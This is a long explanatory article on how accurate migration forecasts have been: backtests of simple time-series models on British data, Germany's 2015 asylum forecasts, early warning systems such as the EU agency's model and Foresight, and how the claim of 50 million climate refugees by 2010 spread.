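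An AR(1) model suits a flow that tends to return to its usual level. A random walk suits a flow whose changes last, for instance because a law has changed for good or because early migrants help friends and relatives to follow. An AR(1) model will give intervals that are too narrow if changes in the flow last, while a random walk will give intervals that are too wide if the flow is stable. A few decades of annual figures are often too few to show which model is right, since a series with φ = 0.9 can look much like one with φ = 1.

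The other three equations were variations on these. One let part of the previous year's disturbance carry over, one modelled the change from year to year, and one assumed a straight-line trend.

### Which forecasts came close

The table gives average percentage errors for the two simplest models, fitted to the data alone. A plus sign means the forecasts were too high.

| Flow | AR(1), from 2003 | Random walk, from 2003 | AR(1), from 2008 | Random walk, from 2008 |
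|---|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens arriving | +15% | +20% | +5% | −3% |
| British citizens leaving | −7% | +14% | +14% | +27% |
| Other EU citizens arriving | −67% | −58% | +1% | +12% |
| Non-EU citizens arriving | −14% | −5% | +6% | +6% |
| Everyone arriving | −28% | −17% | +6% | +6% |
| Everyone leaving | −26% | −4% | +10% | +30% |
| Asylum claims | +49% | +110% | +5% | +19% |

Disney and colleagues concluded that only stable flows, such as the movements of British citizens, could be forecast to within about 15 per cent. From 2003, the AR(1) model forecast that about 95,000 Britons would arrive every year. This was 15 per cent too high on average, and eight of the ten outcomes fell inside the 80 per cent interval, as expected. Nine of the ten time-series forecasts of British departures from 2003 were also within 15 per cent.

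The table also shows small errors for some less stable flows, but nobody could have counted on them in advance. All ten time-series forecasts of EU arrivals from 2003 were between 37 and 67 per cent too low, and none of their 80 per cent intervals contained more than half of the outcomes. From 2008, the same AR(1) equation was only 1 per cent too high. By then the data included the effects of EU enlargement, and no break of similar size followed before 2013. A model's accuracy in a stable period is therefore little guide to how it will perform when conditions change.

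For total departures, anyone who chose between the random walk and the AR(1) model by their accuracy in one test would have picked the less accurate model in the other. In the forecasts from 2003, the random walk was 4 per cent too low and the AR(1) model was 26 per cent too low. In those from 2008, the random walk was 30 per cent too high and the AR(1) model was 10 per cent too high.

Asylum claims produced the largest errors. Claims after 2003 were about half the level the random walk implied. The model with a built-in trend did far worse because it extended an earlier rise, and its forecasts averaged about 15 times the actual number of claims. The same equation was off by only 10 per cent for British departures over the same ten years.

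Forecasts from short series were just as unreliable, and a dozen observations were too few for an analyst to know whether to trust the random walk or the AR(1) model. For new National Insurance numbers, the random walk forecast twice the actual figure, while the AR(1) model was 2 per cent out. For foreign students, the random walk was 1 per cent out, while the AR(1) model was 24 per cent too low, with none of the five outcomes inside either interval.

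Bijak and colleagues concluded that no model is best everywhere, so forecasters should study the flow, then the data, and only then choose a method. Models that did not wrongly assume stability at least represented their uncertainty more accurately. In the forecasts of total arrivals from 2003, for example, only one of the ten outcomes fell inside the AR(1) model's 80 per cent interval, against nine for the random walk.

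### What expert judgement added

Half of the 180 time-series forecasts used Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst expresses beliefs about the unknown quantities as probabilities, known as the prior, and then updates them with data. For example, an expert who thinks a flow has no normal level can give some probability to values of φ of 1 or more. Bayesian methods also let analysts combine several models and carry the uncertainty about each into the final interval.

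The prior made little difference when the data series was long. When the researchers tried several priors for total arrivals, the forecast barely changed unless the expert was almost certain. The prior matters a great deal when the series is short, and the forecast may then mostly reflect the expert's opinion.

Disney and colleagues published detailed results that allow a rough check of whether the Bayesian versions did better, because each of the 90 Bayesian forecasts of the long series has a counterpart fitted to the data alone. The counterpart had the smaller average percentage error in 59 cases and the Bayesian version in 25, with six ties. For EU arrivals from 2008, one equation's error rose from 2 per cent to 52 per cent when it included a prior. The pairs overlap too much for a formal test, and the comparison leaves out the intervals, which are the main reason to use Bayesian methods.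 Still, it suggests that general beliefs about how a series behaves can't replace knowledge of a particular event.

The team tested that second kind of knowledge on the 2004 enlargement by multiplying the constant c by the ratio of the EU's population after enlargement to its population before. This greatly reduced the error of the AR(1) model and of the closely related model that carries over part of the last disturbance, but it hardly helped the other three.

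This happens because c plays a different role in each model. In a random walk, c is only the yearly drift, so raising it by about a fifth makes slow growth slightly faster. In an AR(1) model, c determines the normal level of migration, and because the equation uses logarithms, a small change in c has a large effect on that level. For example, multiplying c by 1.2 raises a normal level of 100,000 to a million, although migration may take many years to approach it.

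The adjusted model's success is open to some doubt. Its range for EU arrivals was centred near 150,000 a year, which was close to the truth, but the stated reasoning does not justify so large an increase over the plain AR(1) forecast of roughly 50,000. If a fifth more people could now move freely, and they were as likely to come as other Europeans, the forecast should have risen to about 60,000. Bijak and colleagues also devised the adjustment after they knew what had happened. They call it crude and suggest asking experts which countries would open their labour markets instead.

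Disney and colleagues also warn that experts tend to be overconfident and may anchor their opinions in past data. They recommend asking people with varied backgrounds and averaging over several models.

### What knowing future unemployment added

Economists often try to improve a forecast by adding the causes of migration to the model. The British team added this year's and last year's unemployment and national income to the AR(1) equation. Income was not statistically significant, so they dropped it.

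A forecaster who uses unemployment to predict migration has to forecast unemployment too. To separate the two problems, the researchers ran one version with the unemployment rates that actually occurred. From 2003, this version was 12 per cent too low for total arrivals, while the plain AR(1) model was 28 per cent too low, so unemployment was useful information. For arrivals from the 15 older member states, which the enlargement did not directly affect, the version with actual unemployment rates was 2 per cent out.

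The intervals were still inaccurate. All ten outcomes for total arrivals fell inside the 80 per cent interval and seven fell inside the 50 per cent interval, and Bijak and colleagues judged the stated uncertainty far too pessimistic. In the tests from 2008, using official forecasts of unemployment instead of the true figures changed the average errors by about one percentage point, so uncertainty about the economy contributed little to the errors, at least in those five years.

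The team then applied the model to people who came to Britain to work, for whom unemployment should matter most. Unemployment helped to explain the past figures, but the forecasts missed the fall in labour migration after the crisis. A cause of past migration may have a different effect in the next recession. The researchers advise against using such models to forecast more than about five years ahead.

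### How official errors grew with time

British statisticians include assumptions about net migration in their population projections. The researchers compared the assumptions in every edition from 1970 to 2012 with survey estimates of net migration, at horizons of one to ten years. The average error grew almost linearly with the horizon.

This is faster than the spread of a random walk without drift, which grows with the square root of time and so is only about three times as large after ten years as after one. The likely reason is that official projections usually hold migration constant after a few years, so they fall further behind each year if the true figure keeps rising. The 2012 edition, for example, assumed 165,000 net migrants a year, but net migration later reached 944,000 and then fell to 77,000.

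Disney and colleagues also cite the demographer Nico Keilman, who found that official projections across Europe tended to underestimate migration. Errors were much smaller in Britain, the Nordic countries and the Low Countries than in Germany, Austria or Portugal. Since most of these countries used similar methods, the more accurate ones may have been lucky.

Past errors can still supply the interval that a projection lacks. One test used the average net migration of the latest five years as a constant forecast and built intervals from the official record of errors. The forecast from 2003 was 48 per cent too low, but its 80 per cent interval contained eight of the ten outcomes, as it should. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one series and the 50 per cent interval contained only two outcomes. But the method doesn't need a theory of migration, only a published record of past forecast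 errors.

The researchers concluded that in many cases errors become too large for forecasts to be useful beyond five to ten years. The OECD's limit of 12 to 18 months is much shorter. The limits differ partly because a forecast's usefulness depends on the type of migration and the decision it informs. An asylum office hiring staff for next spring needs more precision than a ministry planning schools for the next decade.

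### Is a range of 100,000 to 200,000 useful?

The study's best-known result is a forecast that the more reliable models, with expert input, would have produced in 2003. It gave a 50 per cent chance that EU arrivals would average between 100,000 and 200,000 a year from 2004 to 2013. The outcome was just above 150,000. That figure fits arrivals from the whole EU, excluding British citizens, although both versions of the study describe the arrivals as coming from the new member states. Arrivals from the eight eastern countries alone averaged 84,000 a year in 2005 and 2006.

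A 50 per cent interval should contain the outcome about half the time, so one hit proves little. The forecast's uncertainty is also wider than that interval suggests. If the logarithm of the forecast follows a bell curve, the matching 80 per cent interval runs from about 73,000 to 273,000.

A council could not have used these numbers to work out how many school places it needed. But if the remaining probability was split equally, there was a 75 per cent chance of more than 100,000 arrivals a year, a figure about twice the plain AR(1) forecast. Ministers would have found it hard to reconcile that with telling Parliament, as they did based on the Dustmann forecast, that the numbers would not be significant.

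A range also lets planners allow for the costs of being wrong, as Disney and colleagues recommend. Suppose that failing to provide for one arrival costs three times as much as providing for one who never comes. The cheapest plan on average then has a 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, chance of providing for everyone who arrives. On an equal split, that means planning for 200,000. If both mistakes cost the same, the planner should use the median. A planner with only a single forecast of 150,000 would have no basis for choosing between these plans.

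The range was useful for deciding how much spare capacity to plan for and whether to phase in free movement, but it was too wide for setting detailed budgets. Its usefulness also depends on whether anyone would have been confident enough to publish it in 2003, before the arrivals made it look sensible.

### Newer models

The most ambitious Bayesian work since the British test is Jonathan Azose and Adrian Raftery's model of net migration for every country, which the United Nations was expected to adopt for its population projections. Disney and colleagues describe an early version as an AR(1) model in which each country's migration rate returns to its own long-run average. There were only 12 observations per country, so the model uses information from some countries to help estimate the others.

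The prior restricts φ to values between 0 and 1, so the intervals can't widen without limit. This makes projections over many decades manageable but rules out a random walk. The early version also treated good and bad migration statistics the same way, so its intervals may be unrealistic for countries with poor records.

Forecasts for Germany vary widely with such choices. Sardoschau (2020), in *The Future of Migration to Germany*, obtained forecasts from three groups of leading researchers. One group used the Bayesian approach, another used a gravity model (in which larger and closer populations exchange more migrants), and the third used a structural model of economic behaviour. Their figures for net migration to Germany in 2040 differed by millions. Adding data from after 2015 also changed the Bayesian forecast substantially. Assuming that migration will return to its long-run average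 offers limited protection against error if one exceptional period can shift that average.

In *Mixed-frequency VAR*, Barker and Bijak (2025) tried to make better use of economic data. In a vector autoregression, or VAR, each variable depends on its own past values and those of the others, so the model forecasts migration and the economy together. Their version combines statistics published at different intervals and covers 26 of the 32 countries in Europe's common market. It performed reasonably in the short term, although accuracy varied between countries and different variables mattered in different regions. Longer forecasts had high errors, and the researchers suggest using them to build consistent scenarios.

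The good short-term results were in-sample, meaning the researchers judged the model on data they had used to fit it. The OECD warns that a good in-sample fit does not prove predictive power. This was a first demonstration of the method, so it is too early to say whether it would have beaten the simple models in the British test.

According to the OECD's *Migration Anticipation and Preparedness*, a 2026 handbook for governments, simpler models may in many cases do nearly as well as complex ones, and officials can maintain and explain them more easily. The handbook advises forecasting asylum, work, study and family migration separately because they have different causes. Time-series models may be good enough for fairly stable flows. Econometric models can help with work and study migration but tend to fail when patterns change suddenly, and machine learning has shown promise for short-term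 asylum forecasts.

The British results support that advice, because adding complexity to the models did not reliably reduce their errors. The results don't show that simple models are accurate. Complex models also risk overfitting, which happens when a model with many adjustable parts fits chance patterns in past data as if they were general rules. The OECD considers this risk much greater for some kinds of machine learning.

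Forecasters seem to be moving the other way. The OECD reports that they increasingly rely on Bayesian or machine-learning models, except for a few stable categories such as family migration. The popularity of these models is weak evidence that they work better, since the handbook also finds that migration researchers seldom use backtests. A government that buys an elaborate model can ask its supplier for a backtest in which the model is fitted only to data from before the last big surprise, right up to that point.

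## The refugee movements of 2015 and 2022 and the early warning systems built around them

The British backtest had its largest errors on asylum claims, the flow that governments most want to predict. In 2015 and 2022, far more refugees reached European countries than their governments had prepared for. The European Union (EU), national governments and aid agencies have funded early warning systems, which monitor current indicators for signs of change, usually weeks or months ahead.

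### Germany's forecasts for 2015

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) forecasts asylum claims partly so that the 16 states know how many beds to provide. On 18 February 2015 it told the states to expect at least 250,000 first-time applicants that year. In early May it raised the figure to more than 400,000, the government announced in *New Measures Required* (Bundesregierung, 2015). On 19 August the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, said that up to 800,000 asylum seekers would come, about four times as many as the year before, according to *Challenged, but not overwhelmed* (Bundesregierung, 2015).

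The first two figures leave out people who apply again after a refusal. With repeat applications included, the May forecast was 450,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Germany expecting amount of asylum seekers to be double 2014 figures*. Counted the same way, the February forecast was probably the 300,000 that the broadcaster DW reported in *Germany: asylum applications to double in 2015* (DW, 2015).

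German officials registered about 1,092,000 arrivals in 2015 in a computer system that held no personal data, so they counted some people twice and included others who had moved on or gone home. In September 2016 de Maizière cut the total to 890,000, according to DW's *Germany revises refugee influx to 890,000* (2016). BAMF's *The 2015 Migration Report* (2016) records only 476,649 formal asylum applications, so how accurate a forecast appears depends on which measure it is compared with.

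| Date of forecast | Forecast | Error against 890,000 arrivals | Error against 476,649 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | 300,000 | −66% | −37% |
| May 2015 | 450,000 | −49% | −6% |
| August 2015 | 800,000 | −10% | +68% |

The May forecast was close to the number of applications only because BAMF did not have enough staff to take an application from everyone who arrived. According to *Das Jahr 2015* (bpb, 2015), published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, BAMF had received 218,000 applications by the end of July, while 309,000 people had registered as asylum seekers. By the end of November the figures were 425,000 and 965,000. Once an office is overwhelmed, the number of applications measures the office's capacity. Arrivals are the better test of a forecast, since people need somewhere to sleep whether or not they have filed a claim.

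The August forecast was only 10 per cent too low for the full year, but more than half the year was already over. With 309,000 people registered by the end of July, it implied another 491,000 in the remaining five months. Officials registered about 783,000 in those months on the unrevised count, so the forecast was 37 per cent too low for the part of the year that was still unknown.

### A better forecast from one state

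The northern state of Schleswig-Holstein rejected the February forecast within days. Its reasoning appears in a written answer to the state parliament, *Zahl der Flüchtlinge und Asylbewerber in Schleswig Holstein* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2015). In January 2014 the state had taken in 403 asylum seekers, or 5.3 per cent of that year's total of 7,620. In January 2015 it took in 1,087. If January was again 5.3 per cent of the year, the total would be:

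1,087 / 0.053 ≈ 20,500, which the state rounded to 20,000

BAMF's forecast implied only 8,470 asylum seekers for Schleswig-Holstein, which receives about 3.4 per cent of Germany's total under a formula based on population and tax revenue. The state called this unrealistic, and on 26 February it asked the federal government for a forecast consistent with actual arrivals. By the same formula, 20,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein meant about 590,000 in Germany. This simple calculation was still a third below the final count of arrivals, but it was much closer than the official forecast and could be made six months before the federal government conceded that its forecast was too low.

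This is limited evidence, because one month is a small sample and the state was unsure of its own forecast. On the day the state premier told parliament to expect 20,000 people, the state's interior minister, Stefan Studt, told the media to expect 10,000. Studt then sent a parliamentary committee a letter with four scenarios, ranging from 10,000 to 20,000, and warned that arrivals were very hard to calculate so early in the year. The letter, Studt (2015), also gives a better reason to doubt BAMF, whose forecasts for 2014 had proved unreliable too. In August 2014, with four months of the year left, the state had used information from BAMF to tell its districts to expect up to 6,500 people, according to Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (2014). The total of 7,620 was 17 per cent higher.

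The federal government and the states both had a financial interest in the forecast. The federal government had promised the states 1 billion euros for 2015 and 2016, assuming 300,000 applications a year, so a higher forecast strengthened the states' case for more money. Raising the forecast also did not ensure that there were enough beds. Schleswig-Holstein calculated that it needed about 4,140 places to house 20,000 arrivals for six weeks each, but it had firm plans for only 1,350 and was still considering containers on university land.

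### The signals before the 2015 surge

Many of the signs were public. Germany received 179,037 asylum applications in the first half of 2015, up 132 per cent from a year earlier, according to BAMF's *Aktuelle Zahlen zu Asyl* (2015). More than 4 million Syrians were living in neighbouring countries, mostly in Turkey, Lebanon and Jordan. Their savings were running out, and many could not work legally or find school places for their children. Lebanon had almost closed its border to Syrians in October 2014. By the end of October 2015, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) had received only 45 per cent of the 4.5 billion dollars it needed that year for Syrians in the region. UNHCR and the World Food Programme had warned repeatedly that conditions were getting worse. Yet every EU member except the Netherlands cut its contribution to the World Food Programme in 2015, and five stopped contributing altogether,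 according to bpb.

*Predicting Irregular Migration* (Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden, 2023), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), argues that a lack of data was not the main problem, because Europe had plenty of warning signs but gave them too little political attention. The OECD agrees that governments missed visible warnings in both 2015 and 2022.

This is partly hindsight. The 4 million Syrians were people who might move on, and nobody knew how many would, or when. Most had stayed put for years, and even by October 2015 fewer than one in ten Syrian refugees had applied for asylum in Europe. The German figures were also misleading. In the first three months of 2015, half of Germany's asylum seekers came from the Western Balkans, and de Maizière said their future numbers were centrally important and hard to predict. BIBB's *Meldungen im EASY-System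 2015 und Asylanträge für 2014 und 2015* (2016) lists 76,135 applications by people from the Western Balkans in the first half of the year and 34,428 by Syrians. Over the whole year, officials registered 428,468 Syrians and only 102,475 people from the Western Balkans. Anyone who extended the trend from early 2015 would have forecast a large increase, but mainly in people from the Western Balkans, whose claims Germany usually refused.

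Bijak and Mathias Czaika give a more forgiving account in *Forecasting Global Migration* (2020), a special issue of the policy journal Migration Policy Practice. They use "black swan" for a rare event that nobody could have predicted and "grey rhino" for a likely danger that people neglect. In their view, asylum surges began as black swans and have become grey rhinos, because since 2015 every government has known that they happen, though not when or how large they will be. Politicians still have reasons to neglect them. Preparing costs money before the next election, while the benefit may come long after it, and repeated warnings start to sound like false alarms.

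Neither account is enough to judge how good the signals were. That would require counting how often a surge followed when aid ran short or applications doubled, and how often none did.

### Ukraine in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, UNHCR planned for up to 4 million refugees. The number of people who had left Ukraine passed 4 million on 30 March, after 34 days. In late April the agency raised its planning figure to 8.3 million. UNHCR used these figures to order supplies and raise money, and it assumed that the fighting would continue, so the first figure was not a failed forecast in the way BAMF's was. The count of people who left also includes those who soon went back.

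Estimates made before the invasion were about the right size. In early February, American officials warned that a full-scale attack could drive out between 1 and 5 million people. But the forecast was conditional on an attack, which many people in Kyiv and western Europe doubted would happen, although Russian troops had been gathering at the border for months. The signals that the OECD considers missed were therefore mainly signs that war was coming.

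A single number cannot describe a situation in which the number of refugees depends on whether a war starts. Suppose that in January 2022 a forecaster had put the chance of a full invasion of Ukraine at one in five, and expected 4 million refugees if it happened and almost none if it did not. The probability-weighted average would have been about 800,000, which the forecaster did not expect in either case. Giving a government both estimates and the probability would have been more useful.

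Angenendt and colleagues argue that migration models could not have supplied usable figures before the fighting in Ukraine started, because they were not designed to predict sudden escalations. Spotting a coming war is the job of crisis early warning, which uses intelligence, diplomacy and conflict research. Migration models can then use its findings to estimate how many people will move. Once the war had begun, it was reasonable to apply models from other conflicts to Ukraine.

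### From indicators to alerts

In 2012, the European Asylum Support Office, now the European Union Agency for Asylum, set up its Early warning and Preparedness System. At first, governments used it to share data on asylum procedures. The agency later added a forecasting model, which Anthony Albertinelli and three colleagues at the agency describe in Migration Policy Practice.

The indicators come from three places. For countries of origin, the agency counts reports of conflict and other disruptive events in a global database of news coverage, and tracks how often people there search the web for terms about asylum and migration. At the EU's external border, it uses the number of irregular crossings that guards detect on each route. Within Europe, it uses past asylum applications and the share of claims that each country accepts.

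A battle may lead to asylum claims weeks or months later, and nobody knows the delay in advance. The agency therefore copies each data series 25 times, with a different time lag for each copy, which gives about 2,000 variables. An ordinary regression with so many variables would overfit, so the agency uses a method called the adaptive elastic net, which in its standard form chooses the effects β that minimise:

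Σ (y_t − Σ β_j x_jt)² + λ₁ Σ w_j |β_j| + λ₂ Σ β_j²

Here y_t is the number of applications from one nationality in one country in period t, and x_jt is the value of lagged indicator j. The first term is the usual squared error. The second penalises every nonzero effect, so the model drops most indicators. The weights w_j make that penalty larger for indicators that looked weak in an initial fit. The third term stabilises the estimates when several indicators move together. If the model keeps conflict reports from eight weeks earlier and drops the other lags, it has selected a driver and estimated its delay in one step.

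The agency fits the model separately for each pair of origin and destination and refits it over time, so the model can adjust as one driver fades and another grows. But its estimates reflect only what happened in the period the data cover. If a country was peaceful throughout that period, the data do not show how many of its people would seek asylum in a war.

The model forecasts applications up to four weeks ahead, which is enough time to move staff and open a sports hall but not to build a reception centre. Albertinelli and colleagues write that "anyone can predict a crisis once it has already begun", and that systems relying on arrivals at the border are to some extent too late to count as early warning. Their own model includes border detections and past applications, which are probably among its best short-term predictors, so it may be most accurate when it gives the least notice.

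Other systems use more local indicators. UNHCR's Project Jetson forecasts displacement in Somalia partly from the price of goats. *Humanitarian forecasting for displacement* (Petrova, 2025), a thesis comparing such tools, explains that Jetson includes this price because goats need food and water and cannot travel far. Two years after work on Jetson began, it accurately predicted arrivals in 11 of Somalia's 18 regions.

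The last step is to issue an alert. The EU's border agency, Frontex, rates each section of the external border as low, medium, high or critical risk. UNHCR has used a similar scale for emergencies. In early August 2017 it rated Bangladesh a medium risk. Three weeks later, Rohingya refugees from Myanmar began to arrive in huge numbers. UNHCR had few emergency supplies in stock there and a small team used to looking after 34,000 people.

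The obvious remedy is to sound the alarm sooner, but surges are rare, so a sensitive system is mostly wrong when it sounds. Suppose that a surge begins in one month out of 50, that the system catches 80 per cent of surges, and that it also raises an alert in 10 per cent of quiet months. Over 500 months there are 10 surges and 490 quiet months:

correct alerts: 0.8 × 10 = 8

false alerts: 0.1 × 490 = 49

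Only 8 of the 57 alerts (14 per cent) come before a surge, but a government that releases money at every alert pays for all 57. That may be worthwhile if a missed surge is far worse than a false alarm. Readers cannot judge this from a backtest that reports only the surges a system caught.

### Published accuracy and turning points

The EU agency tested its model on past data and found it more accurate than earlier models. But in 2023 Angenendt and colleagues reported that the agency still regarded the model as a work in progress and considered its forecasts too unreliable to share with the European Commission or member states. The agency shared only the model's findings on which drivers were becoming more or less important.

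The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, has published more about Foresight, a model it developed with IBM. Foresight uses more than 120 indicators of conflict, governance, the economy and the environment to forecast how many people from a country will be displaced, one to three years ahead. Alexander Kjærum, an analyst at the organisation, describes in Migration Policy Practice how the team tested the model. For each year from 2010 to 2019, they trained it only on earlier years and compared its forecast for the coming year with the recorded number.

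Foresight's average error was about 8 per cent for Afghanistan and 10 per cent for Myanmar. In both countries the model beat a simple baseline that repeats the previous year's figure, though Kjærum does not say by how much. Preliminary errors for the Central African Republic, Mali, Niger and Nigeria were 15 to 16 per cent. Aid agencies' own planning figures, which Foresight's developers hoped to improve on, had average errors of between 10 and 47 per cent across nine countries, and nearly four-fifths of the figures were too low. But they were more accurate than Foresight in the Central African Republic (10 per cent out, against 15 per cent) and Burkina Faso (47 per cent, against 66 per cent).

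Most people displaced this year will still be displaced next year, so a small percentage error in a forecast of the total can hide a large error in the change. If the number of displaced people in a country rises from 1 million to 1.1 million, a forecast that is 8 per cent too low gives 1,012,000. It misses 88,000 of the 100,000 additional people, who are the ones an aid agency needs to know about.

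In 2019 Foresight forecast that displacement in Burkina Faso would rise by 27 per cent, from 63,000 people to 80,000. It rose to 575,000. The model correctly predicted an increase, but its forecast was 86 per cent too low. Repeating the previous year's figure would have been 89 per cent too low, so the model's more than 120 indicators added very little in the year when a warning mattered most. Kjærum acknowledges that the model did not capture sudden large increases, and advises against using its forecasts directly for decisions. The organisation has since built a second model, which forecasts displacement within regions of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger only three or four months ahead.

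On this evidence, the tools are better at projecting trends than at predicting turning points. The evidence is limited, since ten annual forecasts for a country include few turning points, and the developers ran the tests themselves. Governments publish even less. According to the OECD, many keep their data sources, scenarios and often their models private, so outsiders cannot check them.

The OECD nevertheless thinks the track record is improving. It puts the limit for useful predictions at 12 to 18 months, "even with the right information systems in place". That limit is an expert assessment, not a measured point at which accuracy collapses. BAMF's forecast of February 2015 looked less than 11 months ahead and Foresight's forecast for Burkina Faso looked one year ahead, so both failed within the limit. A short horizon makes a surprise less likely, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate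 if a surprise occurs.

### The SWP's criticism and the developers' case

Angenendt and colleagues interviewed 26 people in German ministries, EU bodies, research groups and aid organisations. They found a wide gap between what politicians expected of the new tools and what the tools could do. Politicians wanted forecasts of arrivals in the EU months in advance. BAMF was developing a system with a horizon of six months, which it might extend to twelve to suit the political planning cycle. The researchers regard such medium-term forecasts as methodologically implausible, because sudden events cause much irregular migration and the data are poor. At the time, none of the EU's competing tools was ready for use.

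The researchers also suggest why governments keep paying for forecasting tools that don't work well. A forecasting project can give an impression of control, help justify a decision ministers have already taken, or give one agency an advantage over another. According to the researchers, Frontex uses its information on irregular migration to win support for its own expansion. Ministries may not use even an accurate forecast, because they lack the staff to digest it and have no fixed procedure for acting on it. A forecast without its margin of error can also help populists present migrants as a threat.

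The researchers based these findings on interviews and did not test the models. They are more positive about humanitarian tools such as Foresight and Jetson, which aid agencies already use for narrower purposes. They recommend spending on better data, emergency relief and crisis early warning before spending on more forecasting tools.

The developers published their case before this criticism, but it answers some of it. Albertinelli and colleagues argue that their system's four-week forecasts help with operations and its year-long record of changing drivers helps with policy. The second claim has held up better, since the agency shares the drivers and not the forecasts. Albertinelli and colleagues also point out that some of an asylum system's future workload is predictable even if arrivals are not. A surge in applications leads to more decisions and then more appeals, so courts can expect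 extra cases some months later. Kjærum agrees with the critics that the harder task is getting people to use a model, and concedes that machine learning is something of a black box. But he maintains that displacement trends are predictable to some extent, especially when experts add their knowledge, and so there is no excuse for being unprepared.

ITFlows, an EU-funded project, built a tool to forecast asylum arrivals. Human rights groups said that governments could use it to turn people away illegally. The team replied that it had clearly defined the tool's purpose. That does not fully answer the objection, because governments can use a forecast of where people will arrive to send border guards as easily as to send blankets.

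### What experts expected for 2030

Governments often ask experts for longer-term forecasts. IOM and the Netherlands Interdisciplinary Demographic Institute surveyed migration specialists about immigration to the EU in 2030, and Acostamadiedo and colleagues summarise the results in Migration Policy Practice. Tjaden, one of the SWP researchers, also worked on the survey. The team invited 1,656 people, of whom 178 took part, and analysed the answers of the 110 with enough relevant experience.

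The experts considered four scenarios, in which incomes in the EU and in migrants' home regions either converged or diverged, and countries either cooperated or acted alone. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's answers and can then revise their own. On average, the experts expected between 2.35 and 2.79 million immigrants a year, depending on the scenario, which was 21 to 44 per cent above the average for 2008 to 2017. They expected between 528,000 and 852,000 first-time asylum applications. The average forecast for applications was below the 2015 and 2016 levels in every scenario.

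The experts disagreed more than these averages suggest. Across the four scenarios, a quarter of the experts' estimates were about 1.8 million immigrants or fewer, and another quarter were at least 3.1 million. That gap of 1.3 million is three times the difference between the highest and lowest scenario averages, so the estimates depended more on which expert gave them than on which scenario they were for. Some experts thought international cooperation would open legal routes, while others thought governments would cooperate to keep people out. Only about one in ten changed their answer after seeing the others' estimates. The experts' average confidence was 41 on a scale of 1 to 100, and those with more experience were no more confident.

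Nobody can score the survey's estimates until 2030, but arrivals have already far exceeded most of them. About 5 million people moved to the EU from outside it in 2022, many of them Ukrainians, and more than 4 million did so in 2023, even though the EU no longer included Britain. First-time asylum applications passed 1 million in 2023 and were about 900,000 in 2024, above the experts' average estimate for every scenario. Migration can fall as sharply as it rises, as it did in Britain after early 2023, so the experts could still be right about 2030.

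## The prediction of 50 million climate refugees by 2010

Nobody counts climate refugees, so it is hard to judge the best-known forecast of climate displacement, the movement of people from their homes caused wholly or partly by climate or weather. Forecasters of work visas or asylum claims can at least compare their figures with an official count, however flawed. In 2011 critics mocked the United Nations for having predicted 50 million climate refugees by 2010. The figure goes back to Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford University. In 1995 he wrote only that the number of refugees from environmental damage of every kind could double.

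### Who predicted what

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped popularize the term "environmental refugee" by publishing *Environmental refugees* (El-Hinnawi, 1985), a booklet by the Egyptian scientist Essam El-Hinnawi. He applied the term to anyone forced out, temporarily or permanently, by a marked environmental disruption, natural or man-made, that endangered their life or seriously reduced its quality. The booklet therefore covers earthquakes, dams, chemical leaks and the after-effects of war as well as drought. The definition would include a family that left Harrisburg for a few days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, as well as Haitian farmers who abandoned eroded land for good. El-Hinnawi gave figures for single events, such as the 200,000 people who fled the Indian city of Bhopal after the 1984 gas leak, but did not forecast a total for 2010.

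Estimates of the world total came later. Jodi Jacobson estimated 10 million environmental refugees in 1988, and many writers repeated the number without checking it, according to *Environmental refugees*, Black's 2001 working paper for UNHCR. Myers also put the number at 10 million or more in *Environmental refugees in a globally warmed world* (1993). He raised it to 25 million in a 1995 study with Jennifer Kent for the Climate Institute in Washington. In July 1995, the Christian Science Monitor's *Massive Flows Of New Refugees Flee Ecological Disaster* reported that the total could double over the next 15 years, which would make it 50 million by 2010.

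Myers was still using these figures in May 2005. In *Environmental Refugees*, a paper for a security conference in Prague, he wrote that the total "could well double between 1995 and 2010". He treated global warming separately, as something that might later affect up to 200 million people.

On 12 October 2005 the United Nations University (UNU) issued the statement that made the number famous, which appears in full in *Ranks Of 'Environmental Refugees' Swell* (2005). It opens by citing "predictions" that the world would have to cope with "as many as 50 million people" by 2010, without naming anyone who had made them. Janos Bogardi, who directed the university's institute for environment and human security in Bonn, gave no figure in the statement but said there were "well-founded fears" that the number might grow exponentially. He had not calculated the 50 million himself, but he discussed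 it with Reuters and called it in some ways a worst case, according to ENN's *Environmental Decay May Prompt Refugee Surge, Study Says*.

Journalists soon dropped the qualifications. Resilience's *50m environmental refugees by end of decade, UN warns* (2005) reported that rising seas, deserts and water shortages "will create up to 50 million" refugees. Leahy's *Millions Flee Floods, Desertification* (2005), published the same day, attributed an estimate of "upwards of 50 million" to the United Nations, turning the upper limit into a minimum. The Telegraph (2007) reported that Yvo de Boer, head of the UN's climate change secretariat, had himself warned in April 2007 that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010.

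UNEP presented the prediction in a map on its website. Machine Design's *Climate refugees from San Diego* (2011) gives the map's title as "Fifty million climate refugees by 2010" and traces the number to a paper by Myers. Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants?* (2011) credits the map to the newspaper Le Monde Diplomatique, but UNEP's director, Achim Steiner, said that a centre in Norway that works with UNEP had produced it. The title changed "environmental" to "climate" and dropped the qualifier "could".

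In April 2011 the journalist Gavin Atkins asked on the website Asian Correspondent what had happened to the climate refugees, and UNEP took the map down. *UN Embarrassed by Forecast on Climate Refugees* (Bojanowski 2011) quotes a UNEP spokesman telling the German magazine Der Spiegel, "It is not a UNEP prediction." That was true, although UNEP had displayed the prediction under its own name. Bojanowski nevertheless wrote that UNEP and the UNU had both "declared" it in 2005. Migration Information Source's *Climate Change and Migration* later cited the UNU's 50 million as an estimate for 2050 rather than 2010.

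### How Myers reached 25 million

Myers built the total from six parts, which he listed again in the Prague paper.

| Group | Environmental refugees in 1995 | Larger group they came from |
|---|---|---|
| African Sahel | 5 million | 10 million who had fled recent droughts, half of whom had returned |
| Horn of Africa, including Sudan | 4 million | 11 million refugees of all types |
| Rest of sub-Saharan Africa | 7 million | 80 million people close to starvation |
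| China | 6 million | 120 million internal migrants |
| Mexico | 2 million | 1 million new environmental refugees a year |
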